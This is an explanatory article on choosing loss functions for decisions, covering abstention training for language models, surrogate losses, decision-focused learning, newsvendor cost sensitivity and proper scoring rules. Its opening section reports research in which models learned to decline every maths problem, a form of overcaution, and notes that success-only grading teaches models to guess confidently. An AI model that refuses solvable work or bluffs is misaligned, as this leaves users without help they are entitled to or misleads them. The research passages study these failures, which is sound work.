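Training on the payoffs works better, at least for small models. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The reward was 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and a value c in between for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". Trying has a higher expected reward than falling back when the chance of success is above c, so c has the same role as the confidence target t.

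The researchers trained two small versions of the Qwen3 model on maths problems, with values of c from 0 to 0.8 and an instruction in each prompt about how careful to be. They then tested the larger version on problems from AIME, an American maths competition. With the most optimistic instruction, it got 79.1% of the problems wrong. With the most careful one, it got 8.9% wrong, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower.

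Those figures also imply that the careful setting solved at most about 18% of the problems and declined most of the rest. At most two thirds of its answers were right, although answering was supposed to be worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 80%. Even so, it was much better than the optimistic setting at separating problems it could solve from those it couldn't. It also solved more problems, with fewer errors, than a model that Arora and colleagues had trained to report its confidence and then made to decline when that confidence fell below a cut-off.

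Standard training on these rewards often failed. In a maze where the model could head for the goal or for an easily reached safe square, it soon learned to go to the safe square every time when c was 0.3 or more, and almost stopped using that square when c was 0.1. The smaller Qwen3 model learned to decline every maths problem when c was 0.4. Standard training compares the rewards of different attempts, so once a model almost always declines, it has hardly any successes left to learn from.

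To avoid this, Arora and colleagues maximised

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(probability of no error).

The first logarithm falls without limit as successes become rare, so the new objective always strongly favors trying for some. If the model solves a problem with probability q whenever it tries, and q is below c, it should never try under the original reward, but under the new objective it should try (1 − c) / (1 − q) of the time. With c at 0.8 and q at 0.5, that is 40%. The new objective is easier to train on, but it permits some guesses that the original reward would rule out.

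The trade-off between success and caution doesn't always appear. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game, a model trained with c set to 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. The difference was largest near the end of a game, when a risky guess carried no penalty for the model trained only to win. Arora and colleagues didn't test the method on coding or other long tasks, where a sensible fallback may be harder to define.

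### Other explanations for confident errors

The experiments by Arora and colleagues support the claim that rewarding only success teaches models to guess. None of these tests changed how a public leaderboard is graded, so they can't show how much leaderboards contribute to errors in the models companies release.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a cause inside the models. They gave ten models a mix of answerable questions and questions that had no answer or lacked necessary information. Before a model produced its first word, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of a refusal. The gap distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81, but the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

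Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Some push towards an answer early in the calculation, and others push towards declining later, often too weakly to reverse the result. They call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Training that rewards guessing could produce this bias, which fits the grading explanation. The failure also resembles a badly placed threshold. Raising the threshold for answering would reduce the 27%, but the models would decline more questions they could answer. Nguyen and colleagues did better by training a small separate model on the activity of these components, which chose correctly between answering and declining 12 percentage points more often.

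Another objection is that models would make things up however they were graded. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) lists evaluation as only one of four sources of hallucination, alongside flawed data, the randomness that makes creative writing possible, and limits on what any program can compute. Its example of such a limit is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve this in every case, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong for infinitely many programs.

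This proves that errors are inevitable only for a model that has to answer. If a model can decline, it may fail to solve a problem and still say nothing false about it. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case, a model that always says "I don't know", which is useless but never wrong.

A more practical problem is that a single confidence target penalizes all wrong answers equally. A target of 75% deducts 3 points for a wrong birthday and the same for a wrong dose of medicine. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores the size of an error, and that a model can express doubt in other ways, such as by leaving out a detail or asking a question. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful answer about Kalai's birthday, but a grader looking for an exact date would probably mark it wrong.

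## Training a model on the real cost or on a standard loss

A clinic that knows the cost of a missed case and of a false alarm could train its model to minimize the total cost on past patients. Developers more often train on a standard loss, such as squared error, and use the costs afterwards to set the threshold. The standard loss is easier to train on, and under some conditions it also leads to better decisions.

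### Why real costs are hard to train on

Most models learn through small changes to their parameters (their adjustable numbers). The computer calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. The gradient gives that direction and how steeply the loss falls along it.

Suppose a clinic treats patients with a predicted risk above 5%, and a missed case costs 19. If the model predicts a 2% risk for a sick patient, the cost is 19. Raising the prediction to 3% is an improvement, but the cost stays at 19 and drops to zero only when the prediction exceeds 5%. The gradient is therefore zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold, where the cost jumps.

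The gradient is also zero almost everywhere when a prediction feeds into a choice among routes, schedules or sets of items. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, explain that a small change in the predicted costs usually leaves the choice unchanged. Even a nonzero gradient can be a poor guide. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, trained a model for a budget-allocation problem and found that the gradient of the decision's cost was often about 100 times smaller than the gradient of the prediction error. In most cases the two gradients also conflicted, so a step that reduced one loss would tend to increase the other.

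A model can train directly on some real costs, such as the newsvendor's, which rises steadily with the size of the error. For costs that jump, people usually train on a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise and, if well chosen, leads to the same decisions.

### Surrogates for yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a model gives each case a score, the user acts if the score is positive, and the outcome is +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. The margin is the outcome times the score, so it is positive when the decision was right. The 0-or-1 loss depends only on the sign of the margin. A surrogate loss replaces it with a curve that falls as the margin grows, so that training penalizes a bad miss more than a narrow one.

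Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out which of these curves lead to the right decisions. If the event has probability p and the surrogate is φ, a score of s has an expected loss of

p × φ(s) + (1 − p) × φ(−s).

A surrogate loss φ is classification-calibrated if, for every event probability p other than 1/2, a score that is zero or has the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best score. Take the exponential surrogate, φ(m) = exp(−m), and an event with a probability of 70%. The expected loss is lowest at a score of 0.42, where it is 0.92. Any score at or below zero has an expected loss of at least 1, so minimising the surrogate leads to the correct decision to act.

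For convex surrogates, the test is whether the curve has a single, well-defined slope at zero and that slope is negative. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that fails, exp(−2m) for margins m up to zero and exp(−m) above it. This curve decreases everywhere but has a kink at zero, so the best score is exactly zero for every event with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and the model gives no guidance on them.

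They also show how far a model's error rate can be above the lowest possible rate, given how far its expected surrogate loss is above its own minimum. The table applies their formulas to a model whose expected surrogate loss is 0.01 above that minimum.

| Surrogate | Loss for a margin of m | Error rate is above the minimum by at most |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 − m, or 0 if m is above 1 | 1 percentage point |
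| Truncated quadratic | the hinge loss squared | 10 points |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | 14 points |

The hinge loss has the tightest guarantee here, although an excess of 0.01 isn't equally easy to reach with each loss. It also discards information, because its best score is +1 for any probability above 1/2 and −1 for any probability below it. A patient with a 1% risk and a patient with a 40% risk both get −1. This doesn't matter if the two errors have equal costs, as Bartlett and colleagues assume, but a clinic with a 5% threshold can't apply it to these scores. It would have to multiply the loss on sick patients by 19 during training, which moves the switch from 50% to 5%, and train again if its costs changed. The exponential loss keeps the probability, because its best score is half the logarithm of the odds, so the clinic could train once and act on scores above −1.47.

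These guarantees assume that the model can give every case whatever score is best for it. Real models usually can't, so two calibrated surrogates can lead to different decisions even with unlimited data.

### How a better prediction can lead to a worse decision

Suppose a driver must choose between two routes. Route A costs 10, which the driver knows, and route B actually costs 9. One model predicts 11 for B, an error of 2, so the driver takes A, which costs 1 more than B. Another model predicts 5, an error of 4, so the driver takes B. The less accurate prediction leads to the better decision because, like the true cost of B, it is below 10.

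Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed judging predictions by this extra payment. Their "smart predict-then-optimize" (SPO) loss is the regret of the decision, which is the true cost of the option that looks cheapest under the predictions minus the true cost of the option that is cheapest. Training on losses of this kind is known as decision-focused learning.

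The SPO loss jumps in the same way as the clinic's cost, so Elmachtoub and Grigas derived a surrogate for it, called SPO+. Write c(w) for the true cost of an option w and ĉ(w) for its predicted cost. Let ŵ be the option that looks cheapest and w* the one that is cheapest. The argument can be laid out in three steps:

1. The regret is c(ŵ) − c(w*). Subtracting and adding twice the predicted cost of ŵ leaves it unchanged, and gives [c(ŵ) − 2ĉ(ŵ)] + 2ĉ(ŵ) − c(w*).
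2. Replace the part in square brackets with the largest value that c(w) − 2ĉ(w) takes for any option. This can only increase the total.
3. Replace 2ĉ(ŵ) with 2ĉ(w*). This can only increase the total too, because no option has a lower predicted cost than ŵ.

The result is

SPO+ = max over w of [c(w) − 2ĉ(w)] + 2ĉ(w*) − c(w*).

The surrogate loss is never smaller than the regret, and it no longer contains ŵ, the part that jumps when a prediction crosses a boundary. It is also convex in the predictions, so if the model is linear, training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

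If the model predicts b for route B, the bracket is 10 − 20 = −10 for route A and 9 − 2b for route B. Adding 2b − 9 to the larger of these gives a surrogate loss of 2b − 19, or zero if that is negative.

| Prediction for B | Squared error | Route taken | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 9.8 | 0.64 | B | 0 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 4 | A | 1 | 3 |
| 14 | 25 | A | 1 | 9 |

Regret is the same for predictions of 11 and 14, so training on it does not favor 11. SPO+ falls by 2 for each unit the prediction drops, until it reaches zero at 9.5. That is halfway between B's true cost and the cost at which the driver would switch, so the surrogate also penalizes predictions that lead to the right decision by too small a margin. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that SPO+ is exactly the hinge loss in a special case with only two possible decisions.

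They prove that minimising SPO+ also minimises expected regret if the costs follow a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean and the model is free to make any prediction. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) adds bounds on how much regret can remain when SPO+ is close to its minimum. Without symmetry, minimising SPO+ can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose B costs 9 on four days out of five and 20 on the fifth, and nobody can tell which kind of day it is. B costs 11.2 on average, so the driver should take A. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest for a prediction of 9.5, which leads the driver to take B at an average extra cost of 1.2. A model trained on squared error would predict 11.2, and the driver would take A.

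Wan and Liu's surrogate, WISE, avoids this problem. When costs add up, doubling all the predicted costs doesn't change the decision, and doubling all the true costs doubles the regret. Wan and Liu therefore scale each list of true costs to a length of 1, train on the squared error against the scaled list, and weight each case by the original length. The best prediction under this loss is proportional to the true average costs, so it ranks A ahead of B in the example. Because the loss is only a weighted squared error, training doesn't require solving the route problem.

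### What the model can represent

The driver needs only the average cost of each route to choose the one with the lowest expected loss. Predicting the average minimizes expected squared error, so ordinary training with squared error leads to the right decisions if the model can represent the true averages and has plenty of data. The driver then needs no special loss, and the model that predicted 5 did well only by luck.

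Training on regret becomes useful when the model can't be right everywhere. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with one route that costs 1 and another whose cost depends on a feature x, such as the weather. The true relationship is curved, but the model is a straight line. The least-squares line fits the data well overall, but it crosses a cost of 1 at about x = 4, while the true crossing is near x = 1, so it recommends the wrong route for values of x in between. Another line fits much worse but crosses in the right place, so its decisions are nearly optimal. Training on regret moves the model's errors to values of x where they don't affect the decision.

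Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the truth. (A mis-specified objective is a different fault, in the quantity being minimised.) Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, studied how misspecification affects three ways of using data to make a decision:

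- Two-step estimation fits a probability distribution to the data by maximum likelihood, then finds the best decision under that distribution.
- Integrated estimation chooses the distribution's parameters so that the resulting decision has the lowest cost on the data.
- Direct optimisation picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the data and doesn't use a model of the distribution.

If the family of distributions doesn't contain the true distribution, direct optimisation has the lowest regret with enough data, followed by integrated estimation and then two-step estimation. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the order reverses if the family does contain it. In that case, two-step estimation not only has the lowest average regret but is also at least as likely as the other methods to stay below any given amount of regret. This is because regret in large samples depends roughly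 on the squared errors of the estimated parameters, which maximum likelihood makes as small as possible. Liu describes the same effect as a loss of information, since a decision's cost reflects only part of what the data contain and training on it wastes the rest.

Hennig and Kutlukaya's simulation with exponential data is a small example of this comparison. Their indirect method fits the distribution and takes its median, which is two-step estimation for absolute error. Both other methods give the sample median, because an exponential distribution can have any positive number as its median.

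The table shows how the comparison depends on the true distribution and the amount of data. Each figure is the percentage by which the expected absolute error of future predictions exceeds the lowest achievable. In the lower half, the analyst still fits an exponential distribution, but the waiting times are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2.

| True distribution | Observations | Fit an exponential, take its median | Sample median |
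|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5 | **6.5%** | 13.0% |
| Exponential | 20 | **1.7%** | 3.4% |
| Exponential | 1,000 | **0.03%** | 0.07% |
| Even spread | 5 | **12.6%** | 14.3% |
| Even spread | 20 | 10.2% | **4.3%** |
| Even spread | 1,000 | 9.4% | **0.1%** |

When the model is right, the two-step method has about half the excess error of the sample median at every sample size. More data hardly helps if the model is wrong, because the fitted median settles at 0.69 instead of 1. With five observations, however, even the wrong model has less excess error than the sample median, which varies a lot between small samples.

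More recent theory covers these intermediate cases. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, show that integrated estimation reduces the two largest components of regret when the model is misspecified, while the two-step method can be better when the model is nearly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) finds that direct optimisation does best, and two-step estimation worst, when the misspecification is severe relative to the noise in the data.

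### How large the gains are

Benchmarks for decision-focused learning are usually designed so that the model is misspecified. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses a linear model to predict the costs of 40 road segments, and a program then finds the cheapest path across a grid. The true costs are a power of a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, so a linear model fits them less well as the power rises. At the eighth power, raising the weighted sum from 0 to 1 triples a segment's cost, while lowering it from 0 to −1 cuts the cost by only about a fifth.

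The table shows the total regret on test cases as a percentage of the total cost of the best paths, averaged over five runs. DBB is an older decision-focused method that gets a gradient by interpolating between the flat parts of the loss, and PEAR is the method Lee and colleagues propose.

| Training method | 2nd power | 4th power | 6th power | 8th power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.135% | 1.97% | 6.56% | 15.43% |
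| DBB | 0.509% | 2.13% | 7.00% | 14.83% |
| SPO+ | 0.120% | **0.76%** | 2.28% | 4.40% |
| PEAR | **0.104%** | 0.77% | **2.14%** | **4.25%** |

The best method reduces the cost of the route by only 0.03% when the linear model is nearly adequate, but by 11% when it is badly wrong. SPO+, the 2017 surrogate, already provided most of that gain, since the differences between it and PEAR are well within the variation between runs. DBB is worse than squared error in three of the four columns, so training on the decision does not guarantee better decisions.

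Noise also reduces PEAR's advantage over squared error. When Lee and colleagues multiplied each cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, regret at the eighth power was 20.7% for squared error and 10.4% for PEAR, so squared error's regret was about twice PEAR's instead of nearly four times.

With such curved data, a more flexible model may not make better decisions than a linear model trained with SPO+. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's route experiments, the linear model made better decisions than a random forest (a flexible method that averages many decision trees), even when the true costs were highly nonlinear. But this comparison used simulated data and only one kind of flexible model, so it doesn't settle how a well-tuned modern network would do.

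PEAR removes the part of the prediction error that can't affect the decision. Suppose an investor divides a fixed sum among three equally risky shares, and a model overestimates their returns by 3, 3 and 6 percentage points. Overestimating all three by the same amount wouldn't change how the investor divides the money. PEAR subtracts the average error of 4, leaving −1, −1 and 2, and trains on those. If the investor may not sell shares short, it also leaves out errors on shares that are firmly excluded from the portfolio.

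Lee and colleagues tested this on real data, with portfolios drawn from 100 large American companies between 2010 and 2024. Regret was 90.8% with squared error and 85.4% with PEAR. A regret of 100% would mean losing an amount equal to the whole value of the best portfolio in hindsight, so both methods were far from the best choice, which is expected when returns are so hard to predict. PEAR's results varied by about 7 points between runs, more than its 5.4-point advantage. Its average annual return was also higher, at 59% compared with 38%, but it varied by about 19 points. All the runs used the same stretch of market history, so we can't tell from them whether the advantage would last.

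The newer methods are also faster than SPO+, which has to solve an optimisation problem for every training example at every step. This is slow if each solution takes minutes. In Lee and colleagues' route experiments, training took 6 to 9 seconds with squared error, 24 to 38 with PEAR and 42 to 49 with SPO+. Wan and Liu report that WISE trained 4 to 100 times faster than other decision-focused methods on a similar route problem. WISE had lower regret than those methods when the linear model was nearly right, and about the same regret when the model was badly wrong. On portfolios of 25 simulated stocks, the gaps between all the methods were smaller, because the best portfolio changes gradually with the predictions.

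Jeon and colleagues use both losses. Early in training, their method follows a direction halfway between the gradient of the prediction error and the gradient of the decision's cost. One version then gradually reduces the influence of the prediction error. They report lower regret and steadier training on three problems. Using the prediction error early seems sensible, because fine-tuning decisions does little for a model that has learned almost nothing about costs.

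A model trained for one decision can also perform poorly on another. Lee and colleagues trained models at the eighth power and then changed the decision problem without retraining. When they swapped the route's start and destination, the decision-focused methods got much worse, and squared error held up best. They suggest that those methods had memorised good paths instead of learning what each segment costs. Squared error also held up best when they allowed short-selling in the portfolio problem. But when they reduced the capacity in a packing problem, squared error got considerably worse, and PEAR had the lowest regret among the decision-focused methods.

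### Weather maps and the trouble with averages

The route problem needs only average costs. Many decisions need more than an average, and weather forecasting shows what squared error leaves out.

Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of four neighbouring towns, each equally likely, and leave the others dry. A model trained on squared error would forecast the average, 10 mm in every town, even though only one town will get rain. Machine-learned weather models trained on squared error have this fault, and their maps tend to become smoother the further ahead they forecast, as the positions of storms become less certain.

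More data or a larger model wouldn't fix this, because the drizzle forecast is the one that minimises expected squared error. Its expected squared error is 300 per town, compared with 600 for a realistic map that puts the whole storm over a randomly chosen town. If the chosen town is wrong, the map is wrong both there and in the town where the storm falls. Training on absolute error doesn't help either, because the forecast that minimises it is the median, which is a dry day in all four towns.

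Whether the smoothing matters depends on the decision. A reservoir operator who needs only the average rainfall over the four towns can use the smooth map, since its average of 10 mm is correct. But suppose 30 mm of rain is enough to flood a town at a cost of 10, and sandbags cost 1 and prevent the damage. Each town should put out sandbags if its chance of a flood is above 10%. The chance is 25%, but with a forecast of 10 mm, no town appears to be in danger.

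Alternatively, the model can produce many possible maps and be trained on a score for the whole set. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, which for each town is the average distance between the forecasts and the actual rainfall, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. The subtraction keeps the score from penalizing a model for varying its maps when the outcome really is uncertain. The table gives the expected scores in the storm example.

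| Forecast | Expected squared error of one map | Expected probabilistic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm everywhere | **300** | 15 |
| Dry everywhere | 400 | 10 |
| Many maps, each with the storm over one town | 600 | **7.5** |

The realistic maps get the better probabilistic score, and each town can read its 25% chance of a flood from them. A town with different costs could use the same maps with its own threshold.

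Even this score misses some errors if it rates each town separately. A model that decided independently for each town whether it rained would also score 7.5, because each town would still have a 25% chance of 40 mm. But only 42% of its maps would contain exactly one storm, while about 32% would be dry everywhere and the rest would have two or more storms. This makes no difference for a single town, but it could be serious for the reservoir operator, because the true total is always 40 mm and the total on these maps ranges from 0 to 160 mm. The training loss would have to score the total too in order to catch this error.

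### Which loss to train on

The choice of loss should start with the quantity the decision depends on. If costs are summed, as along a route, the mean is enough and squared error is a reasonable default. If the decision depends on a quantile, the pinball loss targets it. If it depends on the chance of crossing a limit, or if users have different costs, the model should forecast probabilities. These recommendations have the firmest support because they follow from the mathematics of each loss rather than from benchmark results.

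Once the right quantity is settled, two-step estimation is the better starting point if the model fits well or data are scarce. Elmachtoub and colleagues' theorem supports this for well-specified models with plenty of data, and the waiting-time example shows that two-step estimation can also be better for a wrong model with few observations. Two-step estimation is also safer if the decision problem is likely to change after training. The evidence for this is weaker, because squared error held up best in only two of Lee and colleagues' three tests.

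Training on the decision's cost makes sense if the model has to stay simple, clearly misses a pattern in the data, and will be used for one stable decision. Theory and simulations support this, and the gains can be large. The portfolio test on real data is too noisy to show how much of the gain remains there. SPO+ is a reasonable surrogate if costs are roughly symmetric, and WISE is worth trying if they are skewed or if solving the decision problem is slow.

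An analyst who can't tell how wrong the model is can train it both on the real cost and on a standard loss, then compare the real cost of the resulting decisions on data that neither version has seen. This comparison doesn't need a gradient, so it works even when the real cost isn't smooth. It can still pick the wrong method when data are few. Hennig and Kutlukaya used this kind of test in a simulation with 20 observations, leaving out one observation at a time and scoring the predictions by absolute error. The two-step method, which was better on average, scored better in 6,617 of 10,000 samples.

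## When the costs are uncertain or differ between users

The newsvendor example assumed that a missing unit costs exactly nine times as much as an unsold one. A real shop can rarely be that sure, because nobody records the customers who leave and never return. Before trying to estimate the ratio more precisely, the shop can calculate how much money it would lose by using a wrong ratio.

### Testing whether the ratio matters

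To run the test, the shop picks a few plausible ratios, finds the best order for each, and calculates what that order would cost if a different ratio were correct. The table shows the results for normal demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each percentage is the increase in expected cost compared with that of the best order for the correct ratio.

| Ratio used for planning | Order | True ratio is 4 | True ratio is 9 | True ratio is 19 |
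|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal costs) | 100 | 42% | 127% | 287% |
| 4 | 117 | **lowest** | 12% | 49% |
| 9 | 126 | 8% | **lowest** | 8% |
| 19 | 133 | 25% | 6% | **lowest** |

If the true ratio is 9, planning with a ratio of 4 or 19 does little harm, but planning with equal costs more than doubles the expected cost. A shop that knows only that the ratio is between 4 and 19 can order 126 units, and its expected cost will be at most about 8% higher than necessary. These percentages are the same for any normally distributed demand, because the expected cost and the order's distance from the mean both scale with the standard deviation.

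The shop can also run the test on its own sales records without assuming a normal curve. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024), a study of ordering from incomplete sales data, gives a formula for the difference in expected cost between any two orders.

 For orders Q₁ and Q₂, it is

C(Q₁) − C(Q₂) = u × (Q₂ − Q₁) + (o + u) × [S(Q₁) − S(Q₂)],

where u is the cost of a missing unit, o is the cost of an unsold one, and S(Q) is the average surplus from ordering Q. The average surplus is 8.0 units for an order of 100 and 26.9 for an order of 126, so the difference is 9 × 26 − 10 × 18.9 = 45. That matches the earlier expected costs of 80 and 35.

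If the shop can put probabilities on the ratios, it doesn't need the table. For any given order, the expected cost rises linearly with u, so as long as u doesn't depend on demand, the shop can use the average value of u. If u is equally likely to be 4, 9 or 19, the average is 10.7, and the best order is the 91% quantile, or about 127 units. Averaging the three quantile levels instead would give 88%, which is too low.

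### Why the curve is flat, and when it isn't

At the best order quantity, the expected saving from one more unit equals its expected cost, so a small change in the order hardly affects the total expected cost. The gap between the saving and the cost widens as the order moves further from the best quantity, so the extra cost grows roughly with the square of the error. With a true ratio of 9, ordering 9 units too few adds about 4 to the expected cost, and ordering 26 too few adds about 45.

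Khanra and Soman (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Newsboy Model*, nevertheless found that expected cost is sensitive to errors in the order quantity. This is consistent with the table, because raising the cost ratio from 9 to about 19 changes the order by only 6%, while an order that is 20% too low more than doubles the expected cost. The same 20% shortfall adds only 2.5% to the cost in the economic order quantity model, which balances delivery charges against storage costs. The shop can therefore use a rough estimate of the cost ratio, but a bad demand forecast could still be expensive.

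The curve can be much steeper when the loss has a cut-off. Suppose the traveller from the airport example takes a train that averages 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of only one minute. Waiting still costs $0.50 a minute and missing the flight $300. Her expected loss is lowest, at $1.80, if she allows about 63.3 minutes. If she allows 60 minutes, it is $150.

When demand has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve, the shape of the loss matters more than the ratio of the cost of a unit short to the cost of a unit left over. Suppose demand is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x^1.5. If the true ratio is 9, planning with 4 or 19 raises the expected cost by only 6% or 7%. But if the harm from a shortage grows with its square, the expected loss is infinite for every order size, so the shop can't use it to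 choose one.

The test also misses any harm that the shop left out of the loss. Suppose a shortage of more than 10 units drives away the shop's largest customer for good, at a cost of 1,000. Including this raises the expected cost of ordering 117, 126 and 133 units to about 129, 73 and 53 respectively. Ordering 126 units, which looked best before, now has an expected cost 37% higher than ordering 133. Irreversible harms like this deserve a separate check, because the shop can't average them out over later orders.

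### The best actions over a class of losses

Bayesian statisticians extend this test from a few ratios to a whole class of loss functions. They calculate the range of actions that are best under at least one loss in the class, and the largest regret from using a convenient loss when another is right.

Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, consider a dam for which each metre of height costs 10 and each metre by which the peak water level exceeds the dam costs 100. They simulated 100 peak levels, which averaged 1.94 metres, and found that the best height under this loss was 4.5 metres.

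They then consider every loss whose slope lies between the slopes of two extreme losses. One extreme multiplies the original loss by a factor that rises from about 0.5 for the lowest dams to 1.5 for the highest, and the other uses a factor that falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Across these losses, the best height ranges from 2.7 to 7.7 metres, and a dam built to 4.5 metres could have an expected loss up to 19.5 above the minimum. Under the original loss, that dam's expected loss is about 65.

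More data on the river would hardly narrow the range, because even if the builders knew the exact probability of every water level, how much protection is worth paying for would still depend on which loss in the class they used.

Abraham and Cadre consider a different problem, estimating an average, with losses that penalise squared errors more heavily on one side than on the other, within limits. If the true average were known, the same estimate would be best under all of these losses, so the best estimates converge as data accumulate. With four times as many observations, the range of best estimates is about half as wide and the largest regret is about a quarter as large. In such a problem, collecting data can substitute for agreeing on the loss, whereas for the dam it would be better to ask what a flood would cost.

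The size of the range also depends on the chosen class, and Abraham and Cadre acknowledge that theirs is large. A range of 5 metres therefore doesn't measure how uncertain the real costs of a dam are.

In 1987, the statistician Herman Rubin showed that a decision-maker's loss and prior probabilities can't be separated. Expected loss multiplies the two, so doubling the weight on a flood has the same effect on the decision whether it comes from the probability or the loss. This is one reason it is hard to tell from past forecasts alone whether they reflect a forecaster's costs or mistaken beliefs.

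### Reporting probabilities and leaving the loss to the user

A river authority may serve farmers, insurers and hospitals, whose costs of error differ too much for one estimate to suit them all. It can instead publish the probability of each water level and let users apply their own loss functions. Cressie favours this approach for environmental questions with many stakeholders. Gneiting also thinks forecasts should be probabilistic, but accepts that markets, reporting rules and tradition often require a single number.

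Cressie warns that users have to apply their loss to the whole distribution, because transforming a single best estimate can give the wrong answer. The supplier's five delays of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 days have a mean of 6. If the damage equals the square of the delay, the average damage is 86, but squaring the mean delay gives 36. Publishing probabilities leaves the choice of loss to the users, some of whom may know little about their own costs.

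The forecaster still needs a score that rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. A scoring rule S is proper if

E[S(q, Y)] ≤ E[S(p, Y)] for every report p,

where the forecaster calculates the expectation using q. It is strictly proper if every report other than q has a higher expected score. This is the counterpart for probabilities of a consistent loss.

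The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the scores and the expected absolute error for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30%.

| Reported chance | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
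| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | **0.30** |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only for an honest report, p = q. Absolute error isn't proper, because this forecaster would minimize its expected value by reporting a zero chance of rain.

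The Brier score can also be interpreted in terms of users' costs. Suppose each user acts when the forecast is above a threshold t, and a false alarm costs them t and a miss costs 1 − t. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average cost is half the Brier score. For example, if the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, users with thresholds above 30% don't act and bear the cost of a miss. The average cost across all users is 0.7² / 2 = 0.245, and the Brier score is 0.49. If it stays dry, users with thresholds below 30% bear the cost of a false alarm. The average is then 0.3² / 2 = 0.045, and the Brier score is 0.09.

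Another strictly proper score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It puts more weight than the Brier score on users with thresholds near 0 or 1. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score.

A proper score can still rank the wrong forecast first for a particular user. In the earlier screening example, suppose each person's forecast is the share of cases in their group. The Brier score is then 0.083 for the broad rule and 0.065 for the narrow one, so the narrow rule scores better. But at the clinic's threshold of 5%, the broad rule has the lower cost. The Brier score also averages over users with thresholds of 30% or 50%, whose costs are irrelevant to this clinic.

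### Murphy diagrams

A forecaster can plot the cost at every threshold instead of choosing one average. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls this plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The table gives a few points from the diagram for the two screening rules, using the same forecasts.

| Threshold | Broad rule: cost per 1,000 people | Narrow rule: cost per 1,000 people |
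|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3% | **21.7** | 27.0 |
| 5% | **29.5** | 40.5 |
| 10% | 49.0 | **41.0** |
| 30% | 70.0 | **43.0** |
| 60% | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The curves cross at about 8%, just as the decision curves did, because both diagrams express the same costs in different units.

Murphy diagrams are useful because every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average, with no negative weights, of the costs at different thresholds. If one forecast's curve is never above another's, the first forecast does at least as well under every proper score. Statisticians have known this about yes-or-no events since the 1960s, and Ehm and colleagues extended it to forecasts of means, quantiles and expectiles.

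For a mean, the thresholds are the costs of possible investments. Suppose an investor forecasts revenue of 12 and pays 10 for a project, but the revenue turns out to be 7. The regret is 3. If the project had cost 8, the regret would have been 1. If it had cost 13, the investor would have declined it and had no regret. Every loss consistent for the mean is a weighted average of such regrets over possible project costs, and squared error weights all costs equally. Here the regret rises from 0 at a cost of 7 to 5 at a cost of 12, which forms a triangle with an area of 5² / 2 = 12.5, half the squared error of 25.

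With a finite set of past forecasts, a computer has to compare the curves only at certain values, such as the forecasts and outcomes themselves. Ehm and colleagues applied the method to several datasets:

- For the probability of an American recession in the current quarter, a survey of professional forecasters had lower costs at every threshold than a statistical model based on interest rates. The comparison covered 186 quarters, but the advantage was statistically clear only at low thresholds.
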